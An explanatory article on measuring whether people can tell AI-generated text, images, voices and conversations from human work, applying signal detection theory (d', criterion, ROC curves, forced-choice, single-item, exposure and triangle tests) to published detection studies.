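# Testing whether AI output is indistinguishable from human output: paired, single-item and unannounced designs

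## What "indistinguishable" can mean, and how detection is measured

To test whether people can tell AI output from human work, researchers show them examples of both, which may be texts, images, voices or whole conversations, and record their judgements. Many studies report that people do little better than guessing. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 such studies and found that accuracy varied widely but mostly clustered around chance. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults identified pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, against 54% for models released since 2025. Newspapers state the result more bluntly, as in the Arizona Daily Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

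Percentages like these are hard to interpret without knowing the task behind them. The same judge can accept half of all AI items as human and still pick out the AI item about three times in four when it is shown next to a human one. A reporter could use the first figure to write that AI fools people half the time, which sounds like guessing, or the second to write that people usually spot it, even though the judge's ability is the same in both cases. Signal detection theory, psychology's standard account of how people decide on uncertain evidence, explains how the two figures fit together.

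### Three kinds of test

In a two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) test, the judge sees one AI item and one human item and must say which is which. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, ran such a test with 3,824 people. Each judge read a short story about a deception, a misunderstanding or another complicated social situation, then two answers to a question about it, one written by a person and the other by an OpenAI model (GPT-4 or GPT-5). Half the judges had to pick the human answer and half the AI answer, and they could not choose "neither". The researchers used only answers that had earned full marks for content, so judges could not identify the AI by its mistakes. A forced-choice test yields an accuracy, or its complement, the win rate, which is the share of pairs in which judges mistake the AI item for the human one.

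In a single-item test, the judge sees one item and says whether it is AI or human. In one experiment of *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, fifty listeners labelled each voice as human or AI-generated. Such a test gives a hit rate, which is the share of AI items that judges call AI, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of human items that they call AI. Many papers instead report the pass rate, which is the share of AI items that judges take for human, or one minus the hit rate.

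In an exposure test, people meet AI items in ordinary use, without being asked to look for them or identify them, and researchers record whether they notice. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted 63 exam scripts by GPT-4 to five psychology modules at the University of Reading, alongside 1,134 scripts from enrolled students. The markers, who did not know about the AI scripts, flagged four of the 63 for poor practice or misconduct of any kind, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. They did not flag the other 59 (94%).

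Papers use these names inconsistently. For instance, the "forced-choice task" in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* is in effect a single-item test, because people sort faces into synthetic and real, and their answers are scored as hits and false alarms. To interpret a percentage, readers need to know what the judge saw on the screen and which answers were allowed.

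### Evidence and the criterion

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. In the 1950s psychologists adopted it for psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensation, and David Green and John Swets wrote the classic account, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). The theory applies wherever someone has to tell two kinds of thing apart using imperfect evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection among its uses. In AI detection, the AI items are the signal and the human items are the noise.

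The theory assumes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence of AI origin, which can be expressed as a single number. Many small features contribute to this number. In the answers that Zhao and colleagues collected, dense punctuation pointed towards GPT-5 and typing errors pointed towards a person. The amount of evidence varies among human items, since some people write smoothly and punctuate a great deal, and it varies among AI items too. The theory assumes that the evidence from human items follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It assumes that the evidence from AI items follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a higher mean, d' (pronounced "dee-prime").

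The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the judge's sensitivity, or d'. If d' is 0, the curves coincide and the judge detects no difference between AI and human items. If it is 1, the curves overlap heavily, but 84% of AI items still give the judge more evidence of AI origin than the average human item. If it is 3, the curves hardly overlap.

The judge's answers depend on both sensitivity and the criterion, the point on the scale above which the judge says "AI". The hit rate is the proportion of the area under the AI curve that lies above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the same proportion for the human curve. A judge who lowers the criterion catches more AI items but also labels more human items as AI. Raising it lowers both rates. As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms together is to reduce the overlap between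 the curves, which means a higher d'.

People shift their criterion for reasons unrelated to what they can see or hear. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the judge's instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to separate the guilty from the innocent. A lecturer who dreads accusing an honest student will set a high criterion for answering "AI", and a moderator clearing spam may set a low one.

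Two formulas recover both quantities from the results of a single-item test. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion p into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is roughly 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is roughly −1. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV.

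To derive the formulas, suppose the line stands k standard deviations above the human mean. The share of human items beyond it is F, so k = −z(F). The AI mean lies d' above the human mean, so the line stands k − d' from the AI mean. The share of AI items beyond the line is H, so z(H) = d' − k. Rearranging gives d' = z(H) + k, which equals z(H) − z(F). The quantity c is the line's position relative to the midpoint between the two means, k − d'/2, and substituting for k and d' gives the second formula. The two curves cross at the midpoint, where neither answer has the advantage, so a c of zero means the judge does not lean either way. A positive c means the judge leans towards "human", and a negative c means the judge leans towards "AI".

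*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two formulas to language models that must decide when to act. A model scores a hit if it acts when it should, and a false alarm if it acts when it should not. Papers on AI detection differ in which items they count as the signal. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) uses AI content, so a positive c means a lean towards answering "human". *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* uses human voices, and reports a d' of 1.30 for listeners who heard generic AI voices. Swapping the signal does not affect d' but reverses the sign of c, so anyone comparing c across papers has to check first which items each paper counts as the signal.

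### One judge, worked through

An imaginary judge with a d' of 1 and a c of 0.5 has some ability to tell AI from human items and leans towards answering "human". The halfway point between the curves is at 0.5, and the judge's line is another 0.5 above that, at 1, which is also the mean of the AI curve. Half of the AI items therefore fall above the line, giving a hit rate of 50%. The line is one standard deviation above the mean of the human curve, so only 16% of human items fall above it. The formulas return the starting values from these rates, since d' = z(0.50) − z(0.16) = 0 − (−1) = 1 and c = −[0 + (−1)]/2 = 0.5.

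Given 100 AI items and 100 human ones, this judge labels 50 of the AI items as AI and lets the other 50 pass as human. The judge also labels 84 of the human items correctly and mistakes 16 for AI. Someone tossing a coin would, on average, also let 50 AI items pass, but would mistake 50 human items for AI. The judge and the coin tosser have the same pass rate and differ only in their false alarms.

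If the judge becomes more suspicious or more trusting while d' stays at 1, the two rates move together. The online statistics tutorial WISE gives three pairs of rates that all correspond to a d' of about 1. They are set out here with the imaginary judge's own pair and with the criterion that each pair implies:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 52% | −0.54 |
| 77% | 40% | −0.24 |
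| 50% | 16% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 6.5% | 1.02 |

All four rows reflect the same sensitivity, although a study that published only the hit rates would seem to have found four very different levels of skill. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, whose name also comes from radar, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible position of the line. All four rows lie on one such curve. For a judge with no sensitivity, the curve is a straight diagonal because the two rates are always equal. The greater the sensitivity, the further the curve bows above the diagonal. Researchers can trace the curve by asking for a rating instead of a yes or no. A six-point scale from "certainly human" to "certainly AI" gives five points on the curve, one for each place where the scale can be split into two answers.

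The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises the whole graph in one number that doesn't depend on where the judge draws the line. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation, and it equals the proportion of pairs that the judge would get right in a forced-choice test. The imaginary judge's AUC is 0.76, which is where the "three times in four" comes from. When shown a pair, the judge compares the evidence that each item is AI and picks the item with more evidence. This doesn't require drawing a line, so the lean towards "human" that let half the AI items through doesn't affect the choice.

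The formula for d' assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. If one is wider, d' changes as the criterion moves, even though the overlap stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-width assumption particularly suspect, and note that it can be checked with ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the theory itself by having language models judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. It reversed the order of the answer options, or told the model that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts were AI. Both changes should move the criterion but not the sensitivity. It calculated d' from the AUC so that the result would not depend on the model's threshold.

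A bare figure like the 54% in Das's headline could therefore correspond to very different values of d'. If it were the accuracy in a forced-choice test, d' would be 0.14. If it were the accuracy of unbiased judges in a single-item test, d' would be 0.20. If it were a hit rate, d' would also depend on the false-alarm rate. It would be zero with a false-alarm rate of 54%, and 1.1 with the imaginary judge's 16%. A headline has no room for this distinction, but a reader should expect to find both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in the results section.

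Sensitivity can also be negative. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, two control groups of ordinary adults called about 30% of the synthetic faces synthetic, but suspected real faces more often, giving an average d' of nearly −0.5. Chance can produce small negative values, but not one this large averaged over about sixty people in each group. These people were detecting a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion about which faces were synthetic. Something similar happened with conversation in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), where participants talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at once and then said which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. That passes a Turing test under the usual rules, but a rate so far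 above 50% is poor evidence that the two were indistinguishable, since judges who could find no difference would have split evenly.

### Three claims behind one word

"Indistinguishable" can mean that no observer could tell the AI items from the human ones, that a particular group of judges could not tell when asked, or merely that people did not notice when they weren't asked. The first claim implies the other two, but neither of them implies it. Much of the confusion in reports about AI detection comes from people who have evidence for one of the weaker claims but state the strongest.

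The claim that no observer could tell AI output from human output is about the material. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a failure of encoding, in which the two sets of items overlap so closely that they contain no information about their source, and skill does not help. In a failure of readout, the information is there but the judge does not extract it. A test with human judges cannot distinguish the two, because either would produce a d' of zero. One observer who can tell the items apart would rule out a failure of encoding. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on twelve features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%, where chance would have been 50%. People also did better than chance with GPT-5's answers, though less well than with GPT-4's. This was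 partly because they still treated length as a clue, although GPT-5's answers no longer differed from human ones in length.

Commercial detectors provide the same kind of counterexample. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on a large body of human and AI text, and one, Pangram, had near-zero rates of both false positives and false negatives. The strongest claim of indistinguishability is therefore false for that text, however badly human readers might have done. A detector's failure would be much weaker evidence than its success, because a classifier that performs at chance shows only that the features it can use don't separate human from AI text, and a later classifier may do better.

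A finding that judges could not tell AI output from human output when asked applies to a particular group of people, set of items and set of conditions. A forced-choice test is the most direct way to establish it, because a judge's criterion for calling an item AI doesn't affect the result. A single-item test also works if the paper reports false alarms along with hits, and ideally the AUC. Neither test shows that other judges would do equally badly. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired people to label 300 articles as human or AI. The majority vote of five who often used language models for their own writing was wrong about only one article. If only people who never use chatbots had labelled the same articles, and had scored much worse, their score would have reflected their own ability to detect AI text, not that of readers in general.

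Only an exposure test bears on the claim that people fail to notice AI output when nobody asks them to look for it. It measures both their ability to detect AI and whether the question of AI occurs to them. Research by Zhu and Molnar suggests that it may seldom occur. In two experiments that Molnar described in The Conversation, more than 1,300 people in the United States read AI-generated messages, such as an apology by email, and gave their impressions of the sender. Readers who knew that an AI wrote the message thought the sender lazy or insincere. Readers told nothing about its origin thought as well of the sender as those told that a human wrote it, even if they used AI heavily themselves. Some of them might have done well in a forced-choice test with the same messages. The Reading exam study has a similar limit. Its 94% is the share of AI scripts that passed as human when markers were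 not looking for AI, and Scarfe and colleagues do not report how often the markers flagged the students' own scripts. Without that false-alarm rate, d' cannot be calculated, so the result is strong evidence about the exam system but weak evidence about what an attentive marker could detect.

One experiment shows that one of these claims can be true and another false of the same material. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into online groups of three to work on a task by text chat. In many groups, one or two of the teammates were undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, the researchers asked each participant whether each teammate had been human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option. Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones as AI, which gives a d'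 of 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.26). These rates count "not sure" as a failure to say "AI", but leaving those answers out gives almost the same d'. The two rates imply a criterion of 0.54, so participants leaned towards "human" about as much as the imaginary judge does, but with perhaps an eighth of the sensitivity.

In the groups with two people and one AI agent, a classifier using the chat logs reached an AUC of 0.98, equivalent to a d' of about 3. An observer with the right method could therefore easily tell the agents from people, but the participants who had just worked with them could barely do so, if at all. Answers given after the question was raised cannot establish whether any participant had already suspected a machine.

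## Showing judges a pair

Judges who compare two items get more answers right than equally sensitive judges who see one item at a time. The size of the gain follows from the two bell curves of signal detection theory.

### Why comparison raises accuracy

Evidence of AI origin has a mean of d' for AI items and 0 for human items, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A judge who picks the item with more of this evidence is right whenever the AI item's evidence exceeds the human item's.

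This difference also follows a bell curve, with a mean of d' − 0 = d'. When two quantities are independent, the variance of their difference (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their variances. Here that is 1 + 1 = 2, so the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. Zero lies d'/√2 standard deviations below the mean, and the share of the curve above zero is the judge's accuracy:

accuracy in pairs = Φ(d'/√2)

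The function Φ (phi) reverses z. It converts a point on the standard bell curve into the proportion of the area to its left.

With single items, an unbiased judge puts the criterion midway between the two curves, at a distance of d'/2 from each mean. The judge then labels a proportion Φ(d'/2) of the AI items correctly and the same proportion of the human items. Dividing d' by 2 instead of 1.41 gives a lower accuracy:

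| Sensitivity d' | Accuracy in pairs | Accuracy with single items, no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 69% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% |

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the gain from geometry. Each pair is a point on a graph, with the evidence from the left item on one axis and the evidence from the right item on the other. Pairs with the AI item on the left cluster around (d', 0), and pairs with it on the right cluster around (0, d'). By Pythagoras, the centers of these clusters are √2 × d' apart, whereas the two kinds of single item are only d' apart.

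The imaginary judge, who leans towards "human", classifies 50% of the AI items and 84% of the human items correctly when they are shown singly, an average of 67%, compared with 76% in pairs. According to the two formulas, accuracy in pairs exceeds unbiased single-item accuracy by at most about eight percentage points. The number of items shown at once therefore cannot fully explain a 20-point difference between two published accuracies.

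The formula d' = √2 × z(accuracy) converts accuracy in pairs back to sensitivity. A common mistake is to use the single-item formula instead. A researcher who enters 76% accuracy in pairs as a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 24% gets a d' of 1.41 instead of 1. The opposite mistake is to apply the pair formula to a single-item test that is called forced choice. Georgeson, in *Sensitivity and Bias*, gives the example of an observer who reports whether a set of dots drifts left or right, which requires the single-item formula.

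### Why pair accuracy equals the area under the ROC curve

Accuracy in pairs equals the AUC even if the evidence scores are not normally distributed. For example, suppose a judge's evidence scores are 2, 5 and 6 for three AI items and 1, 3 and 4 for three human items. There are nine ways to pair an AI item with a human one. The AI item with a score of 2 scores higher than only one human item, while the other two score higher than all three, so the judge gets seven of the nine pairs right.

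Lowering the criterion past one score at a time traces the ROC curve for these six items. Passing 6 and 5 raises the hit rate to two-thirds with no false alarms. Passing 4 and 3 raises the false-alarm rate to two-thirds. Passing 2 raises the hit rate to 1, and passing 1 raises the false-alarm rate to 1. The curve is a staircase, and the area beneath it is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1) = 7/9.

The two numbers are equal because each AI item adds one horizontal strip to the area. The strip's height is that item's share of all the AI items. Its width is the share of human items with less evidence than that AI item, which is also the chance that the judge would choose correctly if shown that AI item beside a randomly chosen human one. Landy proves the general case by adding up infinitely thin strips in the same way.

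A researcher who has collected ratings of single items can therefore predict how the same judges would do with pairs. A perfect AUC of 1 would convert to an infinite d', so *Represented but misread* caps the AUC just below 1, which limits d' to 3.64 with 100 pairs of texts. Some papers report a different measure, A', which also estimates the area under the curve but does not convert in this way. In an example by Stanislaw and Todorov with a d' of 2, the predicted accuracy in pairs is 92% but A' is 0.89.

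The prediction assumes that the evidence from the two items is unrelated. Matched items may break this assumption. If both answer a question about tax law, both may sound stiff, and the stiffness cancels out when the judge compares them. If the evidence from the two items has a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the difference is √(2(1 − r)). For a d' of 1, a correlation of 0.5 reduces this standard deviation from √2 to 1 and raises accuracy from 76% to 84%.

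It also assumes that the judge compares the items. A hurried judge might read only the first text and answer "first" if it seems to be AI and "second" if it doesn't. The imaginary judge would then answer "first" on 50% of the trials where the AI item came first and on 16% of the others. Accuracy would fall to 67%, the same as with single items, and the lean towards "human" would reappear as a preference for answering "second".

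Finally, the judge has to give both items equal attention. If careless reading doubled the standard deviation of the evidence from the second item, the standard deviation of the difference would be √5 and accuracy would again be about 67%.

Experiments on perception suggest that these conditions often don't hold. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, compared a task in which observers chose between two successive stimuli with an identically timed task in which they gave a separate yes-or-no answer to each. The results did not show the √2 advantage the theory predicts. The conversion table is better used as a benchmark, and a researcher who needs to know how judges handle single items should test them with single items.

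### Real and generated cars and buildings

In *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide which images are real. They showed 255 engineering students at Delft pairs of pictures, each made up of a real photograph and an image from Midjourney 6.1. Each student saw 40 pairs, half of cars and half of buildings, for five seconds each. The students pressed a left or right key as quickly as possible to mark the AI image, and after each pair they were told whether they were right.

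Some of the cars and buildings looked ordinary and others futuristic. The researchers expected students to take a futuristic look as a sign of AI, so they used ten pairs of each possible combination. The d' values in this table come from applying the √2 formula to their accuracies:

| Real image | AI image | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Futuristic | 91.3% | 1.92 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 75.8% | 0.99 |
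| Futuristic | Futuristic | 70.6% | 0.77 |
| Futuristic | Ordinary | 55.4% | 0.19 |

The students' overall accuracy was 73.3%, counting the 2.4% of trials with no answer as errors. When they did answer, they were right about 75% of the time. They answered faster when the futuristic image was the AI one (1.9 seconds) than when it was the real one (2.4 seconds). One pair showed an AI picture of an ordinary building and a photograph of a futuristic one, and only 42.6% correctly picked the AI picture.

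A simple model accounts for most of this pattern. It assumes that a futuristic look adds a fixed amount to the evidence that an image is AI, whether or not the image really is. The top and bottom rows then imply that the look adds about 0.87 standard deviations and actual AI origin about 1.06. When both images in a pair have the same look, its effect should cancel out and leave a d' of 1.06, which is close to the 0.99 for ordinary pairs but further from the 0.77 for futuristic ones. The students were therefore using a misleading clue nearly as strong as all the genuine ones combined. Using only the pairs in the top row would have suggested that people are very good at spotting Midjourney images, while using only those in the bottom row would have suggested that they can barely do it.

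De Winter and colleagues suggest that their judges did better than the near-chance results of many other studies partly because pairs may be easier than single images. An accuracy of 73.3% in pairs corresponds to a d' of 0.88, and an unbiased judge with that sensitivity would still get 67% of single images right. The pair format can therefore explain only part of the gap, and the rest must come from other differences, such as the images, the feedback or the judges, who were mostly men in their early twenties.

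### Making the pairs

The items in a fair pair differ in who or what made them and in as little else as possible. Food scientists follow the same rule in similar tests of products that taste almost alike. According to *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat*, if the samples differ in anything besides the change under study, researchers cannot know which difference the tasters noticed.

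The usual way to match topics is to give the model a task that a person has already done. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), researchers had Anthropic's model Claude write a new introduction for each of 60 research papers. They showed a reader all 120 introductions one at a time, keeping the two introductions for each paper at least 20 places apart so the reader would not notice the pairing. The reader correctly labelled 54 of the 60 AI introductions and 54 of the 60 human ones, which gives a d' of 2.56. If shown the same introductions in pairs, this reader should get about 96% of the pairs right, or more if the shared topic helped.

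Length and format can reveal which item is AI-generated. If the AI text is the longer one in 90% of pairs, a judge who always picks the longer text will score 90% without reading either one, which converts to a d' of 1.8. Bullet points, curly quotation marks, a standard image size or the absence of background hiss in a voice clip can have the same effect. These clues work with single items too, but they are easier to see side by side, and judges would soon learn them if they got feedback after each pair. Before the test, researchers can try rules that ignore the content, such as "the longer one is AI", and change the pairs if any rule does much better than 50%.

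Judges can also identify the AI item because they recognize the human one. Some of the students in Delft knew that one of the buildings existed, so they concluded that the other picture must be the fake, without seeing anything wrong with it. Using human items that the judges don't know prevents this.

Matching narrows the claim that a test can support. If a chatbot usually writes longer answers than people do, length is a real clue in everyday use, and a test with trimmed answers measures only how well judges do without it. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues used only answers with full marks, so they learned whether judges could recognise GPT-4 and GPT-5 by their style, but not how often a mistake would have exposed them. Researchers should report what they matched and how, and could also show some judges unmatched pairs to see how much difference matching makes.

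The question needs the same wording throughout the test. When a pair contains one AI text and one human text, answering "Which one is AI?" also answers "Which one is human?", but the two wordings may lead judges to look for different things. "Which one is more natural?" measures preference, since a judge might know which text is AI and still find it more natural.

Judges will also choose a "human" text when a pair has no correct answer. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 251 people to choose the text "written by a human" in a total of 1,999 comparisons. Both writers in every pair had used an AI chatbot, and the only difference was that one had been warned that a detector would scan the work. Judges chose the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time. This differs significantly from chance (p = 0.0002), but the test treats the comparisons as independent even though the texts came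 from only 21 writers, so a few unusually human-sounding texts could have produced the result. Even if the preference is real, 54% is not a detection accuracy, because no pair contained a text written without access to AI.

### Position bias

Judges in forced-choice tests can lean towards "first" or "second", or "left" or "right". Yeshurun and colleagues reanalysed 17 earlier experiments from three laboratories and found little support for the common idea that such tests are unbiased. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) also reanalysed published data and found that the order of the stimuli often had a strong effect on accuracy. These were perception experiments, but judges who read two long texts one after the other have at least as much reason to treat them differently. In Delft, where the pictures appeared side by side, the students usually looked at the left one first.

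Randomising the order, so that the AI item comes first in about half of the pairs, keeps a judge's preference for one position from being mistaken for skill at spotting AI output. If the AI item came first in 70% of pairs, a judge who always answered "first" would score 70%. De Winter and colleagues used one fixed sequence of positions for their first eight students, then randomised it for everyone else.

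Even with random positions, a lean lowers accuracy. As Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, explain, a d' of 1 produces 76% accuracy only if the judge has no preference for either position. Otherwise, accuracy is too high when the AI item is in the preferred position and too low when it is in the other. The remedy is to record the answers separately for each position and calculate

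d' = [z(H) − z(F)] / √2

H is the share of AI-first trials on which judges answer "first", and F is the same share for AI-second trials. The evidence from the first item minus the evidence from the second has a mean of d' on AI-first trials and −d' on AI-second trials. Its standard deviation is √2, so the two means are 2d'/√2 = √2 × d' standard deviations apart. z(H) − z(F) estimates that distance, and dividing it by √2 gives an estimate of d'.

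Suppose judges answer "first" on 80% of AI-first trials and 50% of AI-second trials. They are right on 80% of the AI-first trials and 50% of the AI-second trials, so their overall accuracy is 65%. Converting 65% directly gives a d' of 0.54. The formula that accounts for position gives (0.84 − 0)/√2 = 0.60. Omitting the √2 would give 0.84.

A stronger position bias lowers accuracy further. If the imaginary judge, with a d' of 1, favored "first" enough to choose it on 95% of AI-first trials, they would also choose it on 59% of AI-second trials. Accuracy would drop from 76% to 68%, and converting 68% directly to d' would give 0.66 instead of 1. Position bias makes judges look less able than they are, so researchers who ignore it are more likely to conclude, wrongly, that people cannot tell AI from human work.

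The formula treats a lean towards one position as a shifted criterion, meaning that the judge needs less evidence to choose that position than the other. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* offers another explanation, that judges are sometimes undecided and favour one answer when they guess. The two explanations fit ordinary forced-choice data equally well but lead to different estimates of sensitivity. Letting judges say that they are undecided helps to distinguish between the explanations. In an AI test, researchers could ask for a choice and then ask whether it was a guess, which would keep accuracy comparable with other forced-choice tests.

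### Odd-one-out and same-different tests

A judge may see a clear difference between AI and human items without knowing which kind is which. That judge could score 50% or well below in a forced-choice test, like the adults who took real faces for synthetic ones more often than the reverse. Tests avoid this problem if judges only have to detect the difference.

In an odd-one-out test, which food scientists call a triangle test, the judge sees two items of one kind and one of the other, and picks the odd one. *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques* traces the method to quality checks on whisky and beer. The test should use all six possible orders (AAB, ABA, BAA, BBA, BAB and ABB, where A is AI and B is human). A judge who guesses will be right a third of the time.

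Not knowing what to look for makes the task much harder. Examples by Bi and Kuesten, in *Thurstonian scaling for sensory discrimination methods*, show the accuracy that corresponds to a d' of about 1 in several tests:

| Test | What the judge does | Accuracy at d' ≈ 1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, two items | Finds the AI item | 76% | 50% |
| Forced choice, three items | Finds the one AI item among three | 64% | 33% |
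| Duo-trio | Says which of two items is of the same kind as a reference item | 58% | 50% |
| Triangle | Finds the odd one out of three | 42% | 33% |

Someone shown one AI text and two human ones would find the AI text 64% of the time if asked for it, but only 42% of the time if asked for the odd one out. A judge looking for the odd one out picks the text that seems furthest from the other two, and when the curves overlap this much, that text is often a human one. Asking for the odd one out, known as a triangle test, also gives a less precise estimate of d'. In Bi and Kuesten's examples, each with 100 judgements, the estimate's variance is about 2.6 times as large for the triangle test as for the two-item forced choice, so a triangle test needs far more judgements to be as precise.

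In a same-different test, the judge sees two items and says whether they are of the same kind. Some pairs contain one AI and one human item, and others contain two AI items or two human ones. The judge again needs a criterion for how large a difference justifies the answer "different", so researchers must report how often judges said "different" for each kind of pair. They can also ask for ratings and draw an ROC curve, but the area under it does not mean the same as in a single-item test. *An area theorem for the same-different experiment* (1999) shows that, if judges go by the size of the difference, this area equals the best accuracy an unbiased judge could reach by classifying each item separately and then checking whether the labels match, which is only 57% for a d' of 1.

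These tests work best when items of the same kind are nearly identical, like two glasses of whisky from one bottle. Two people's essays can differ from each other more than either differs from an AI essay, and a judge may choose one as the odd one out because of its opinions or jokes. Using three answers to the same question reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The conversion to d' is also less reliable for essays, because they vary along many dimensions. *Standard Practice for Estimating Thurstonian Discriminal Distances* (2020), from the standards body ASTM, gives procedures for all of these tests but assumes that items vary along only one.

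If the researchers matched the items carefully, a result well above chance still shows that judges noticed some difference between them. It does not show that anyone could have said which item came from the AI. Statistical significance also does not show that the difference was large, because, as *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* points out, it depends on sample size too.

### What the pair leaves out

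People who wonder whether something is AI-generated rarely have a matched human item to compare it with. A teacher marking an essay does not have another version that the student certainly wrote alone, and someone who gets a phone call apparently from a distressed relative hears only one voice. The teacher can sometimes compare the essay with the student's earlier ones, but those will be on other topics and may also have involved AI.

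Judges in a forced-choice test also know that exactly one of the two items is AI, as do judges in a three-party Turing test like Jones and Bergen's. Outside the test, a reader may find two suspicious product reviews that are both AI, or neither. Finding one more machine-like than the other does not settle whether it is AI, so the reader also needs a criterion for how machine-like a review must be before judging it to be AI.

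## Showing judges one item at a time

Without a second item for comparison, a judge's answers depend on how readily the judge says "machine" (the criterion) as well as how well the judge can tell machine output from human output (sensitivity). The same is true of a two-party Turing test, in which the judge talks to one partner and then says whether it was a person or a machine.

### Why the pass rate does not measure detectability

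If the imaginary judge's sensitivity stays at 1 and only the criterion moves, the results change as follows:

| Criterion c | AI items judged human (pass rate) | Human items judged human | Accuracy with equal shares | Accuracy in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 69% | 69% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 84% | 67% | 76% |
| 1 | 69% | 93% | 62% | 76% |

The judge's ability to tell AI output from human output is the same in every row, and so is the accuracy in pairs. Yet the middle pass rate looks like chance, and a reporter could use the bottom one to write that AI fools people more than two times in three.

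Accuracy changes less than the pass rate because one kind of error falls as the other rises. When c rises from 0 to 0.5, the judge misses 19 more AI items per 100 but mislabels 15 fewer human items per 100 as AI. When c rises from 0.5 to 1, the judge misses another 19 AI items per 100 but mislabels only 9 fewer human ones, so accuracy falls faster.

A pass rate of 50% is compatible with a d' of 0, 1 or about 2, depending on whether the judges accept 50%, 84% or 98% of the human items as human. The pass rate is therefore informative only alongside the rate at which the same judges accept human items. With equal numbers of AI and human items, accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between those two rates. A study that shows judges only AI items can't measure the second rate, so a high pass rate could mean that the AI was convincing or that the judges tended to call any item human.

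Real judges can differ in this way by much more than the table suggests. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, had 19 AI models sort 198 portraits into real photographs and AI images. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick classified 82% of the AI portraits as real, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 classified only 4% as real. But Opus also classified 68% of the real photographs as AI, against 1.5% for Llama. Their d' values work out at about 1.3 for Opus and 1.1 for Llama, so the two models were almost equally sensitive. Their criteria, −1.10 for Opus and 1.45 for Llama, were the most extreme of all 19.

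### Running a single-item test

The human items should match the AI items as closely as they would in a forced-choice test, but no judge should see both versions of an item. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 40 speakers and an AI clone of each voice. Every participant heard 20 of the speakers and clones of the other 20, so nobody could compare a clone with its original. Judges may also know an item from elsewhere. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), the analysts could mark an image as one they had seen before, and the researchers excluded those answers.

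After each answer of "AI" or "human", judges should rate their confidence. As *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains, a two-way answer and a three-point confidence rating combine into a six-point scale. The imaginary judge might use it like this for 100 AI items and 100 human ones:

| Answer | AI items | Human items | Hit rate so far | False-alarm rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
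| AI, high confidence | 16 | 2 | 16% | 2% |
| AI, medium | 15 | 5 | 31% | 7% |
| AI, low | 19 | 9 | 50% | 16% |
| Human, low | 19 | 15 | 69% | 31% |
| Human, medium | 15 | 19 | 84% | 50% |
| Human, high confidence | 16 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns add up the answers from the top down, and each row gives one point on the ROC curve. The third row gives the judge's actual hit and false-alarm rates, and the others show what a more cautious or more suspicious judge with the same ability would have scored. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.74, slightly below the judge's true AUC of 0.76, because the lines run below the curve. Software that fits a smooth curve through the points avoids most of this underestimate.

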